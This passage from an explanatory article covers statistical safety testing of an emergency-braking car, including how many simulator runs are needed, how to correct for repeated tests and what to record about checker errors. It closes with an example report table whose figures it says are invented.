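number of runs = −ln(α) / highest acceptable hazard rate

Here α is the chance of accepting a car whose hazard rate is exactly at the limit. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 and an α of 5%, the engineer needs 29,957 runs without a hazard.

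Repeating the test makes a lucky pass more likely. If ten repairs all leave the hazard rate at the limit, the chance of passing at least once is 40%. An engineer who plans for up to ten attempts can divide α by ten, which raises the required sample to 52,983 runs.

The checker needs fresh test data too. If it flags all 59 hazards in a new random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 5%. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a tool that calculates how much test data is needed to check a requirement and warns developers when they have used a test set too often. They can then use the old set for development.

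### What to report

A count of counterexamples is hard to interpret without the number of runs, the checker's error rates and the reasons for rejecting some of the flags. Cui and colleagues recommend recording, for each run, the software version, the requested and actual conditions, the outcome and a note explaining the verdict. Recording both sets of conditions matters with generative simulators because they don't always produce what was requested. In Cui and colleagues' main experiment, the simulator fully met only 304 of 360 requests.

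The table is an example report, with invented figures, for the emergency-braking car. The team wants to use the checker on recorded video later, so it first tests the checker in a simulator that stores positions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Car software 3.1, checker 1.4, simulator 2.0, all unchanged during the test |
| Specification | The car's bumper always stays more than 5 m from the pedestrian |
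| Source of truth | Positions stored by the simulator |
| Scenarios | Speed 5–15 m/s, distance 20–60 m, varying brightness and coat colour, no excluded regions |
| Checker errors on 30,000 random runs | Missed 3 of 30 violations (10%), flagged 60 of 29,970 safe runs (0.2%) |
| Checker errors on 20,000 searched runs | Missed 52 of 160 violations (32.5%), flagged 132 of 19,840 safe runs (0.7%) |
| Runs flagged in the search | 240 |
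| After removing checker errors | 108 (132 removed) |
| After removing simulator faults | 102 (6 removed) |
| After removing unavoidable violations | 72 (30 removed) |
| Confirmed failures of the car | 68 (4 unresolved) |
| Attribution by ground-truth replay | Perception 41, planning 15, both 9, unclear 3 |
| Audit of passed runs | A program rechecked all 19,760 and found 52 violations, 47 of them with dark coats |
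| Unresolved | 4 flagged runs close to the car's stopping limit, 3 failures with no clear attribution, 52 missed violations not yet investigated |
| Stopping rule | Not met: the car caused 22 of the 30 violations in the random runs, and the rule allows none |

The checker missed violations about three times as often in the search as in random runs. The random sample contained only 30 violations, so the checker's miss rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Nearly all the misses found in the audit involved dark coats, which gives the team a more specific reason not to use this checker on recorded video yet.

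The car's failure rate comes from the random runs, not the 68 confirmed failures. It failed in 22 of 30,000 random runs, or about 1 in 1,400. After repairing the car, the team has to draw another 30,000 random scenarios, because it has already used the first set to judge the old version.
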